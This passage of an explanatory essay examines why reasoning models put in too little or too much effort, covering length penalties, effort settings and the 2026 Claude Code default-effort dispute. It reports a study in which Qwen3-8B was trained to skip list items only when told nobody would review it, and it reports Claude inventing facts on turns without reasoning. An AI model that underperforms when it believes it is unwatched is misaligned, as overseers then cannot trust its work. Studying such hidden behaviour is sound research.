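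The sharp drop looks more like the policy of a model that can detect when it has succeeded than like the smooth decline in the table. The experiments also suggest that a tradeoff can go wrong because effort depends on how hard a task seems. Someone who underestimates their chances may withdraw effort from a task they could do, and a model that estimated its chances could make the same error.

When people can't tell how hard a task is, the theory predicts that the importance of the goal will directly determine their effort. *Effect of Brain Stimulation on Effort Is Task Dependent* explains that this doesn't match their effort to what the task needs, but it keeps them from putting in more effort than the goal is worth. Reasoning models often have the same difficulty, since most of those Sun and colleagues tested were poor at choosing an effort level from a task's description.

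### Whether models respond to what an answer is worth

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use more tokens on questions that are worth more points. Seven open models took mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model saw every question and its point value at the start, had one token budget for the whole exam, and could work in any order or skip questions. In one version, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15.

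The number of tokens a question received had almost no relation to its points. It depended much more on the question's place in the exam:

| Correlation of tokens spent with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used fewer tokens on the later ones. Harder questions got more tokens, but this effect weakened as the token budget had to cover more questions. Fan and colleagues infer that a model keeps working on a difficult question once it has started, and doesn't plan in advance which questions should get more tokens.

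They also gave each model every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens. In one set of ten-question exams, the models had spent 32% of their tokens on questions they still got wrong when given them separately. When the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points, the two strongest models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, still mostly worked in order, and scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable questions came first. In the 20-question exams, a prompt to plan the budget led the five smaller models to seriously attempt 54% of the questions instead of 40%, but did not make them favour the valuable ones.

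This is evidence against the idea that these models compute a tradeoff, since any tradeoff depends on the value of success. The models could still compute one on a single problem, because dividing a budget among 20 questions is harder than deciding when to stop on one, and a model may not keep track of how many tokens it has used. The study also didn't include any of the leading closed models.

Other work suggests that models often stop too early or too late. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gave agents an explicit step for deciding what work to do next. With three frontier models and four benchmarks, these agents used more of their budget and did better than ordinary agents in every comparison at the main budget settings. The ordinary agents had therefore left useful work undone, though the gain doesn't show that this work was worth the extra resources. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly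 Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that models often write redundant reasoning even though they implicitly know when they could stop, because the usual way of sampling tokens obscures this knowledge.

### Giving up partway through

A model may learn how hard a problem is only by working on it. Suppose that half the problems it receives have *T* = 10,000 and half have *T* = 1,000,000, and that it can't tell them apart but would recognise a right answer. At the price used above, the harder problems aren't worth starting. The longer the model works without success, the more likely the problem is to be one of the harder ones, and after about 23,000 tokens the expected gain from another token falls below its cost. If the model always stops there to avoid wasting tokens on the harder problems, it will give up too early on about 10% of the easier ones, and it would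 have solved nine in ten of those with another 23,000 tokens.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, developed a rule for stopping partway through a reasoning trace. At each token, the system estimates the chance that the attempt will end in a right answer. If the estimate falls below a chosen value *r*, it ends the attempt and hands the problem to a fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. Setting *r* to 0.3 means valuing the handover as much as a 30% chance of a right answer. Davidov and colleagues prove that if the estimates are perfect, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing the attempt, or than applying the same threshold before the model starts.

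In practice the estimates are imperfect. The team trained a small network to predict eventual success from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally at each token. On olympiad problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When the rule stopped 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods. For Qwen2.5, which normally got 43% right, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

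These percentages cover only the answers the models gave. Phi-3 answered a tenth of the attempts and got 64% of those right, which is 6.4% of all attempts, down from 16%. At this setting the rule cut off about 60% of the attempts that would have succeeded, which makes sense only if the fallback is good. Less aggressive settings would cut off fewer of them.

The network also estimates the chance of success if the model continues in its usual way. If a model habitually drops good ideas, the estimate may be low for a problem that the model would solve by persisting. And although the model's hidden states contain information about the chance of success, a separate network was needed to act on that information. These results show that a system can make the tradeoff partway through an attempt, but not that an ordinary model does so when it stops.

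### Whose cost counts

The stopping point depends on the cost per token, *c*, which differs between parties. A developer who uses a model through an API pays for each token. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so extra tokens cost nothing until the subscriber reaches a usage limit, though they still take time to generate. The provider pays for the computing. For the model itself, *c* is zero unless its training penalized length.

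Suppose a problem has *T* = 50,000, and each token costs the user 0.000002 of the value of a right answer but costs the provider 0.000015. The best length for the user is about 115,000 tokens, which gives a 90% chance of success. The same rule gives the provider a best length of about 14,400 tokens, an eighth as long, with a 25% chance of success.

Developers can also build the tradeoff into the model through training. De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small Llama models with a reward equal to how much a reasoning trace raised the probability of the right answer, minus a penalty for the trace's length. Compared with a standard method that kept any trace leading to a right answer, the models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens, with slightly higher average accuracy. They also cut their reasoning more on easy problems than on hard ones. With this approach, researchers choose the size of the penalty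 during training, and the model doesn't need to calculate the tradeoff when a user asks a question.

### The Claude Code default

In 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its widely used coding agent, and later reversed the decision. When Claude Opus 4.6 was released in Claude Code in February, the default effort was high. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, some users then complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that it used too many tokens. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent on most tasks at medium effort but much faster, and users' allowances lasted longer. On March 4 Anthropic changed the default to medium and explained the change in a dialog inside the program.

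Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the effort setting more visible, with notices at startup and a selector, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the high default on April 7. It later called the cut "the wrong tradeoff", because users had said they preferred to have more intelligence by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

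A small drop in average success can hide a large drop on hard tasks. In the illustrative rule, the chance of success is 1 − *cT*, where *c* is the price of a token. Doubling *c* from 0.00001 to 0.00002 lowers success from 99% to 98% when *T* is 1,000, but from 60% to 20% when *T* is 40,000. If most test tasks are easy, the average will barely move, but people with hard problems will notice. Anthropic hasn't said whether this happened in its own tests.

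Two other faults make the complaints harder to interpret:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Less work unless the user raised the setting |
| Bug in a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Claude lost its earlier reasoning on every later turn and became forgetful and repetitive |
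| Instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 | April 16 to April 20 | Scores 3% lower on one evaluation |

The bug could make the model look careless even when it had reasoned at length, because the model no longer had access to its reasons for earlier changes.

### The log analysis and Anthropic's reply

The most detailed complaint appeared in early April as issue 42796 on Claude Code's public GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD. benvanik (2026) posted a version of the analysis with the same counts in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. According to its introduction, Claude wrote it from that user's data, covering 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1.

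The analysis estimated that the typical length of a block of reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February. Claude also read less before editing files. It read 6.6 files per edit until February 12, 2.8 from then until March 7, and 2.0 later in March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

Lower effort would be expected to reduce file reads, since the setting affects tool use as well as reasoning. But most of the decline came before Anthropic changed the default effort setting on March 4. The other two faults began too late to explain it, one in the last week of the data and the other after the data ended.

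The user also began running more sessions at once, going from one to three in February to five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. The analysis acknowledges this expansion but still attributes much of the extra cost to worse reasoning, without a comparison that could separate the two. Its best-known figure is also weak evidence. A script that stopped Claude from quitting early was used 173 times in 17 days, compared with none before March 8. The user wrote the script in response to the problem, so the earlier zero may only reflect that the script didn't exist yet.

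Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, disputed the analysis on GitHub and Hacker News. Cherny wrote that a recent update had hidden Claude's reasoning from the interface and saved transcripts without changing the reasoning itself, and that this had probably skewed the analysis. But that can't explain the drop in late February, because according to the analysis, no reasoning was hidden until March 5.

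Cherny also named two changes that would have reduced reasoning: the switch to medium effort as the default, which he dated to March 3 in this reply, and the introduction of adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6 on February 9. The second fits the timing of the drop much better, but because adaptive thinking arrived with a new model, it's impossible to tell from the logs which of the two was responsible. According to the blog post *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo replied that the team had already been using maximum effort and that it hadn't helped. If so, the change of default didn't affect their sessions.

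Another user in the Hacker News discussion then sent Anthropic five sessions that had gone badly. After reading them, Cherny confirmed that every request had used high effort and wrote that the data pointed to adaptive thinking "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns". Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and part of a code identifier. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested switching adaptive thinking off as a temporary fix.

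This is a first-hand admission that Claude sometimes reasoned too little at a high setting, but it covers only five sessions chosen by a dissatisfied user. Claude also needed to look up the right identifier, since reasoning alone would not have produced it, though it might have been more likely to do so after some thought. The user who sent the sessions tried the fix and reported similarly poor results, while another user said it helped a great deal. Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking among the three causes in its April account.

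### Whether Anthropic was saving computing power

Many users suspected that Anthropic had cut the default reasoning effort to save computing power. Axios reports in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* that the company denied any connection with computing constraints. Anthropic also says that it never intentionally degrades its models. But it told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*).

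*The Claude Code Nerf* argues that subscriptions make such cuts inevitable. In the log analysis, usage in March would have cost $42,121 at Amazon's prices for the same model, while the user paid $400 in subscription fees. Amazon's prices are not Anthropic's costs, though, and March was an extreme month. February's usage would have cost $345, less than the fee.

The interests of users and Anthropic also overlap. Users benefit from faster answers. They also benefit when their allowances last longer, but Anthropic sets those allowances, and limited computing power is one reason to have them. Outsiders can't tell how much weight Anthropic gave each consideration, and it could have had good reasons of both kinds.

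### A tradeoff the user did not choose

One could object that the tradeoff isn't the user's if the user doesn't know about it. A user who would gladly wait ten minutes for a correct repair gains nothing from a quick wrong one, even if the provider's calculation was sound.

Anthropic announced the change in a dialog, and Claude Code users could reverse it, which partly answers the objection. People also delegate many such decisions, and few people want to approve the length of every reasoning trace. A default can serve users well if it is close to what they would have chosen with full information.

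But it isn't clear that users made an informed choice. One person in the Hacker News discussion didn't know about the change until the quality of the work had collapsed, and lost perhaps a day repairing the damage. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some subscribers to Anthropic's other products couldn't change the default at all. Most Claude Code users stayed on medium, but people often leave defaults alone, so this doesn't show that they preferred it. And because effort is a credence good, even a user who saw the dialog couldn't easily tell how much worse the results would be at the lower setting.

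The objection is therefore right about who is responsible, but the tradeoff explanation could still be true, because the model may have done less work due to a tradeoff that someone at Anthropic made. Users shared in that decision if they read the dialog and kept the medium setting, but not if they never saw the dialog or couldn't change the setting.

The five sessions on Hacker News are different because the user's requests asked for high effort, and Claude still answered some of them without reasoning. If that was a tradeoff, it didn't come from the user or from Anthropic's choice of default. Either adaptive thinking underestimated how much reasoning those turns needed, or the model skipped the reasoning without any tradeoff being made.

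## Low effort as a disposition learned in training

Claude may have skipped its reasoning on some turns of the Hacker News sessions because of a habit it learned in training. On this view, training teaches a model a rule for when to stop reasoning, and the model keeps following that rule whether or not the current user wants it to reason less.

If a model's effort is a fixed habit and not a weighing of effort against reward, the model should stop reasoning at about the same point whatever a right answer is worth. The habit may still come from a developer's tradeoff. For example, a developer might penalize each token during training, and the model might go on saving tokens for users who have no reason to save them. In the exam study by Fan and colleagues, a question's point value had almost no effect on the number of tokens it received, which fits a fixed habit better than a weighing of effort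 against reward.

Low effort would support this explanation if tokens were free and the user had said so. So would a model succeeding where it had failed, after a change that added no knowledge about the problem, such as a general instruction to be thorough, an adjustment to the model's internal state, or a little retraining. Such a success isn't enough by itself, since a model that weighs effort against benefit would also infer from an instruction to be thorough that the answer matters. Effort that rose and fell with the stakes would count against a fixed habit, and so would failures that persisted however long the model worked.

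### How a length penalty can reward giving up

A length penalty is a training signal that lowers a model's reward as its reasoning gets longer. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the plain version, in which *L* is the number of tokens and λ is the charge for each one:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − λ*L*

With a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token, a trace that ends in a wrong answer gets a reward of −0.1 if it uses 1,000 tokens and −0.3 if it uses 3,000. Training makes the better-rewarded kind of attempt more likely, so here it favours shorter failed attempts.

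Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens used, whether or not the answer is correct. A correct answer after 3,000 tokens then earns 0.7. Using 3,000 tokens instead of 1,000 lowers the reward by 0.2, so the longer attempt earns more on average only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. If a hard problem has a 5% chance of success at 1,000 tokens and a 20% chance at 3,000, the average reward is −0.05 for the short attempt and −0.10 for the long one. Training then favours the short attempt, although the long one would succeed four times as often.

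The effect can be stronger on problems that the model never solves. A common training method called GRPO, which DeepSeek uses, has the model make several attempts at each problem and scores each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If four wrong attempts use 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, their advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out λ, so a penalty a tenth as large would give the same four numbers. Without any penalty, all four rewards would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem. So even a tiny length penalty can teach a model to give up quickly on problems it can't yet solve, and it might then do the same on problems it could solve with more work. If the developer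 leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the pressure toward shorter attempts shrinks along with λ.

Other penalties behave differently. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to follow a length given in the prompt, using two rewards. L1-Exact penalises any distance from a target length, in either direction:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − α × |target − *L*|

L1-Max treats the length as a limit and gives every wrong answer zero:

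reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) × [α × (limit − *L*) + 0.5]

The part in square brackets can't go below 0 or above 1. With α = 0.0003 and a target or limit of 3,000 tokens, the rewards compare as follows:

| Trace | Plain penalty | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

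L1-Exact penalizes a short wrong answer more than a long one, and it pushes the model to use its full token quota even when fewer tokens would be enough. L1-Max doesn't reward quick failure, but it can still lead a model to stop too soon. If the model has a 40% chance of success at 1,000 tokens and a 70% chance at 3,000, the average rewards are 0.40 and 0.35, so training favors the shorter attempt even though it is less reliable.

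*Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* gives the model several problems at once with a shared token budget and rewards it for the share it solves correctly, instead of penalizing tokens directly. With four problems, extra reasoning that raises the chance of solving one by 30 points adds 0.075 to the expected reward. If that reasoning leaves no room for a last problem with an 80% chance of success, it also lowers the expected reward by 0.20. Extra reasoning that displaces nothing is not penalized. This is a sensible way to teach a model to use fewer tokens, but a model that has learned to leave room for other problems might still reason too little when a user gives it only one hard problem.

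Training can also favour short answers by accident. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a computing cluster that may interrupt any job at any time. If the system restarted interrupted responses from scratch, short responses would be more likely to survive, and the model would learn to write shorter ones. Suppose half of a model's responses run to 5,000 tokens and half to 50,000, and interruptions arrive at random, on average once every 50,000 tokens. About 90% of the short responses would finish uninterrupted, compared with 37% of the long ones. After enough restarts, about 71% of the completed responses would be short. DeepSeek prevents this by saving each token as the model writes it and resuming interrupted responses where they stopped.

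### How developers train effort levels

DeepSeek-V4 has three modes: no reasoning, high and maximum. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, with a different length penalty and a different limit on the amount of text for each mode. It then merged more than ten specialists into one model by distillation. In this step the merged model, or student, writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the specialists. The quantity that training reduces is

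loss = Σ *w*ᵢ × KL(student ‖ specialist *i*)

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from a specialist's, and *w*ᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to that specialist. Since the end marker is itself a token, the student copies when the specialists stop as well as how they do mathematics. The distillation formula contains no charge for length, so any economy the student shows is a habit it has taken over from models that did face one.

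In maximum mode, DeepSeek also puts an instruction before the user's request. It begins "Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted" and tells the model to write out every step and rejected hypothesis. When DeepSeek tested its larger model on mathematics in this mode, it also reworded the problems to ask for a rigorous proof of the answer, "to elicit deeper reasoning". So DeepSeek relies on wording to get more work out of the model even at the top setting. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later report, says accuracy and output length both rise steadily with the effort level.

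The American company Thinking Machines lets users of its open model Inkling set the effort level to any value from 0 up to but not including 1. Its documentation page, *Thinking effort*, lists presets of 0.3 for low, 0.9 for high (the default) and 0.99 for xhigh. During reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines wrote the effort level into the system message, the instructions that come before the user's request, and adjusted the penalty per token to match. Over more than 30 million attempts, the model learned to vary its amount of reasoning with the stated level. A user who later sets the effort to 0.3 gets behaviour that suited the penalty used in training, regardless of what tokens cost that user now. Sun and colleagues found that Inkling failed many problems at low effort and solved them at a higher level, which is largely what this training was intended to produce.

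Inkling's reasoning also became terser during training, dropping grammatical words but staying readable. Thinking Machines attributes this to the pressure for efficiency alone, since the reward didn't target style. A shorter trace from such a model may contain as much reasoning as a longer one from another model.

Kimi's *Use reasoning effort*, the documentation for the open model Kimi K3, lists three effort levels, with max as the default. Developers who don't change the setting therefore get the highest level, whatever the model learned in training.

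L1 gives the most detailed public account of how length training affects a model. Aggarwal and Welleck started with a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 40,000 mathematics problems. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each problem, choosing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained the model for 700 steps with the L1-Exact reward, then for another 120 with L1-Max. Afterwards, the average length of its responses to mathematics problems was within about 3% of the requested length.

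The model still adjusted its output length to the instruction on subjects outside the training set, including law-school admission questions, graduate-level science questions and a general knowledge test, although it missed the target by 20% to 40%. The disposition explanation requires that a stopping rule learned on one kind of problem also operate on others. The rule did transfer here, but it was a rule for following a stated length.

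The Korean company Naver adapted the method for a larger model. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), Naver first trained the model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward to teach it to control the length of its reasoning. It then used L1-Max for about 100 steps to shorten the reasoning wherever possible.

### Reasoning length before the reasoning starts

If training has fixed a stopping rule, traces of it might exist inside the model. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for them in QwQ-32B and four models distilled from R1, in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*. They recorded each model's activations after it had read a mathematics problem but before it had written any reasoning, then fitted a linear formula to predict the length of the reasoning from those activations. On held-out problems, the correlation between predicted and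 actual length was above 0.8.

Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this. The problems came from five levels of difficulty, and harder problems lead to longer traces, so a formula that only detected difficulty could predict length fairly well.

Their second experiment changed the activations. The team averaged the activations for hard problems and subtracted the average for the easiest ones. The result is a direction, *r*, along which the model's state moves as problems get harder. Using levels two to five in turn as the hard problems gave four almost identical directions, and the shift was larger for harder problems. The team then added some amount of this direction to the model's activations:

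new activations = old activations + *s* × *r*

Negative values of *s* shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, while the length of the final answer stayed the same. Moderate positive values lengthened the reasoning and sometimes improved accuracy. These effects arise partly because moving along the direction changes the score of the marker that ends the trace, which makes the model more or less likely to stop.

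| Model | AIME 2024, unchanged | AIME 2024, with added direction |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.3% | 29.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.4% | 55.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 61.3% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.4% | 66.7% |

The adjustment contains no information about the particular problem, so these gains suggest that the models had been stopping too soon, or working less carefully than they could, on some of the problems they failed. But the gains are small, removing between 2% and 15% of each model's failures. The scores are consistent with eight attempts at each of the 30 problems, which would make the largest gain 14 extra right answers out of 240. Any one of the five gains could be luck, though it is less likely that all of them are. On an easier test, MATH500, no model gained a full percentage point. Pushing further along the direction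 brought no more improvement and could lower accuracy.

The direction comes from the difference between hard and easy problems, so adding it may work by making the model treat a problem as harder than it otherwise would. If so, the model may have learned to match its effort to an early impression of difficulty, which would lead it to put too little effort into a hard problem that looks easy. This could explain the Claude turns that had no reasoning, but nobody outside Anthropic can examine Claude's activations to check.

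Models seem to revise their initial estimate of a problem's difficulty as they work. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined activations at the end of each reasoning step, using blank lines to separate the steps. The team fitted a linear formula to activations from 600 mathematics problems, and it closely predicted how much reasoning remained at each step on problems it hadn't seen. They also asked models to rate the difficulty after each step, from "almost solved" to "missing key insight". These ratings tended to fall as the reasoning went on, though not steadily.

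Tu and colleagues' formula measures difficulty as the number of tokens left before the model stops, which isn't the same as the number the problem still needs. If a model is about to give up on an unsolved problem, few tokens remain, so the formula treats the problem as nearly finished. The signal can therefore indicate when a model is likely to stop, but not whether stopping is a mistake.

### Unfinished answers and "lazy" reasoning

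Some research calls model behaviour that looks like low effort "laziness". The most direct attempt to measure it is *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025). Ma and Liu gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek models three kinds of request: a physics question with several parts, a list of challenges in making AI safe, and an essay of a stated length. Each model answered once normally and once with an added instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible.

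| Model | Request | Words, ordinary | Words, extra instruction | Ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Physics question | 313 | 552 | Missed two of five topics |
| GPT-4o | Eight AI challenges | 299 | 269 | Gave five of eight |
| GPT-4o | 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 | A third of the length |
| DeepSeek | Physics question | 152 | 414 | Incomplete |
| DeepSeek | 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 | 13% of the length |

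The essay results fit the disposition explanation quite well. The user had asked for 1,000 words, so GPT-4o wasn't saving tokens on the user's behalf, and it came close to that length once a second instruction repeated the request. The models also seem unlikely to have forgotten the request, since in another of Ma and Liu's experiments they retained key facts and instructions well through a chaotic 200-turn conversation.

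But the study is too weak to support much. It has only a few prompts, and the table gives one word count for each condition. The researchers also made the model's choice of words more random at the same time as they added the instruction. Their automatic measure of coverage gave GPT-4o 0.90 for the list on which it supplied five of the eight items, so the measure misses some omissions. Most importantly, they counted words in the answers of GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model. A 326-word essay is shorter than the user wanted, but it isn't a failure to solve a problem that more reasoning would have solved.

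Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *D-CORE*, use "lazy reasoning" for almost the opposite behaviour, in which a model writes a great deal but does little to break the task into parts. They studied Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, on tasks that require a series of tool calls over several turns. They sampled 20 attempts per request and sorted the model's thoughts into four types: breaking the task into parts, reflecting on errors, checking results, and drawing inferences. The model spent a reasonable amount of its reasoning breaking down mathematics problems and single-turn tasks, but very little breaking down the longer tasks. Much of what it wrote on those was repeated reflection that led nowhere, and this pattern was common in failed attempts.

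Prompting the model to divide the task and carry out the parts in order improved the results considerably. Xu and colleagues then trained the model to work this way. They showed it correct sequences of tool calls and had it break down each task and reason through each part. They retrained the same model on the resulting 40,000 examples, then applied a round of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on multi-turn tasks rose from 33.0% to 63.8%. A version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning with a similar reward, but without learning to break tasks down, scored only 26.8%.

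These failures resemble insufficient effort, in the sense of working less carefully than the model could, because they were avoidable and a general instruction was part of the remedy. But the model was using too many tokens, and using them poorly, rather than saving them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model being unable to divide up tasks and compensating with trial and error. Their retraining also used correct tool calls as a guide, so some of the improvement may come from new knowledge.

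Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a low-effort habit. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to process only some of the items when given a list and something to do to each. The model skipped items only when the system message indicated that nobody would review its responses. The team also trained a model without the habit for comparison.

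In ordinary behavioural tests, the two models showed the hidden behaviour at indistinguishable rates. The team tried ten ways of drawing it out, such as starting the model's answer for it or asking it to play a character other than an assistant, and collected 100 responses to each. The models did differ when the team trained them further on open examples of leaving tasks unfinished, with only part of each model's weights free to change. The model that already had the habit learned the behaviour faster. This effect was less clear for this habit than for the other four the team tested, and in a second experiment that compared different hidden habits, even the model trained to leave tasks unfinished was slow to learn to do so openly.

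Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a habit with such a specific trigger. But the experiment shows that an evaluator can't rule one out by testing a model in one setting. A coding model that finishes every item on a test list may still skip some items in a long session that differs from the test in ways the evaluator didn't think of.

### The same training also makes models think too long

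Models waste a great many tokens, which suggests that training does not generally teach them to economise. The basic reward for a right answer gives a model no reason to stop once it has one. *Concise-9B*, discussed in the first section, found that more than half of one model's reasoning tokens came after its answer had stopped changing.

Tu and colleagues found that they could remove much of this extra reasoning without losing accuracy. Whenever their formula predicted that little reasoning remained, their system made the model less likely to produce words that begin another round of reflection. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this cut tokens by 16% to 39% across six mathematics tests, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly on each. A cruder method that suppressed such words throughout the reasoning cut more tokens, 44% on AIME 2024, but accuracy on that test fell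 from 50% to 40%. So some of the reflection was needed, often for the harder problems.

Larger models also use more reasoning than they need, as the cost comparisons by Sun and colleagues showed. Most of the failed attempts that researchers have compared with successful ones were longer.

This rules out a general disposition to economise, at least in the models researchers have tested, but not a narrower one. A stopping rule that suits the problems and penalties of training can make a model stop too early or too late on other problems. If a model misjudges the length a problem needs by a factor of two, too high half the time and too low the other half, it will use 25% more tokens than necessary on average and still stop too early on half its problems. Aggarwal and Welleck write that reasoning models sometimes waste tens of thousands of tokens and at other times stop too early on complex problems,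 and HyperCLOVA's developers likewise report that reinforcement learning can lead to either error.

The best test of whether a length penalty causes the early stopping is to train the same model with and without one. Aggarwal and Welleck come closest to this. They compared L1-Exact with a version of the same starting model that they trained under the same 4,000-token limit but with no reward for length. L1-Exact was about 1% less accurate, and most of the difference was on AIME, where a model without a target can write very long traces for the hardest problems. L1-Max matched the unpenalised model, often with half the tokens that L1-Exact used. A habit of stopping too soon would also do the most damage on AIME, but the prompt told L1-Exact how long to think, so it was following an instruction rather than a habit that the user didn't want.

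## Low effort as a limit of capability

A model may still stop too early after its developer removes every length penalty. It may have no useful way to continue, so that more tokens produce only repetition, or it may be able to continue but fail to detect that its answer is wrong. The user sees a short attempt and a wrong answer in both cases, but only the first case is a failure from inability.

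### Making a model continue

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, a method for controlling how long a model reasons. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the system removes the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. The system can also insert the marker early to cut reasoning short. The team used the method on a Qwen model they had trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30. Adding it more times did not improve accuracy further and could send the model into a loop.

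Graphs of this method show accuracy rising steadily with the number of tokens. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, argues that most of the rise comes from the runs that the experimenters cut short. Those runs show that a model needs the tokens it normally uses, but not that it would gain from more. Wu then added "Wait" to the responses of four other models on the same 30 problems, in up to three runs each:

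| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Answers the first "Wait" left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The models often wrote something like "Let's re-check this" and then repeated their earlier solution. After the second "Wait", R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reproduced its previous response word for word 56% of the time. Sampling tokens more randomly reduced the copying but made most of the models less accurate. Sometimes the answer flipped back and forth. When asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model chose 9.11, switched to 9.8 after one "Wait", and returned to 9.11 after another.

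Making a model extend its reasoning many times can substantially lower its accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, forced three small models distilled from R1 to keep reasoning. On grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980.

Ghosal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by the spread of the model's answers, which they found to increase with each "Wait". In their simplified picture, answers lie on a line, the model's answers follow a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve centred on the right answer. Let *d* be the distance between the two centres and *S* the combined spread. The expected reward is then proportional to

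(1/*S*) × exp(−*d*²/(2*S*²))

The chance of landing near the right answer is largest when the spread of the model's answers, *S*, equals *d*, the distance between its typical answer and the right one. If the typical answer is wrong, more spread helps at first by putting some answers near the right one, then hurts by scattering them too widely. More spread only hurts if the typical answer is already right. Ghosal and colleagues therefore call the early gains an illusion of better reasoning. I think this picture is too simple to support that conclusion, since answers to mathematics problems don't lie on a line and a model can also gain by finding a real mistake.

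They also split the same budget among several independent attempts and took a majority vote. With 16,000 tokens, this gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one long forced trace. The models could therefore use those tokens much better than they did in the forced traces.

The choice of prompt also matters. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a specially trained token and finds larger gains. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul more recently retested budget forcing on several model families and with other keywords, and again found that it helps only in some cases. Nearly all of this work uses small or older open models, because an outsider can't remove the end marker from a commercial model's hidden reasoning.

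### Learning to use more tokens

Developers limit the length of each attempt when they train reasoning models, and a model may not reason effectively past that limit. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave several open models up to 32,000 tokens, about one and a half to two times their training limits, on AIME 2025. Accuracy hardly improved between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens.

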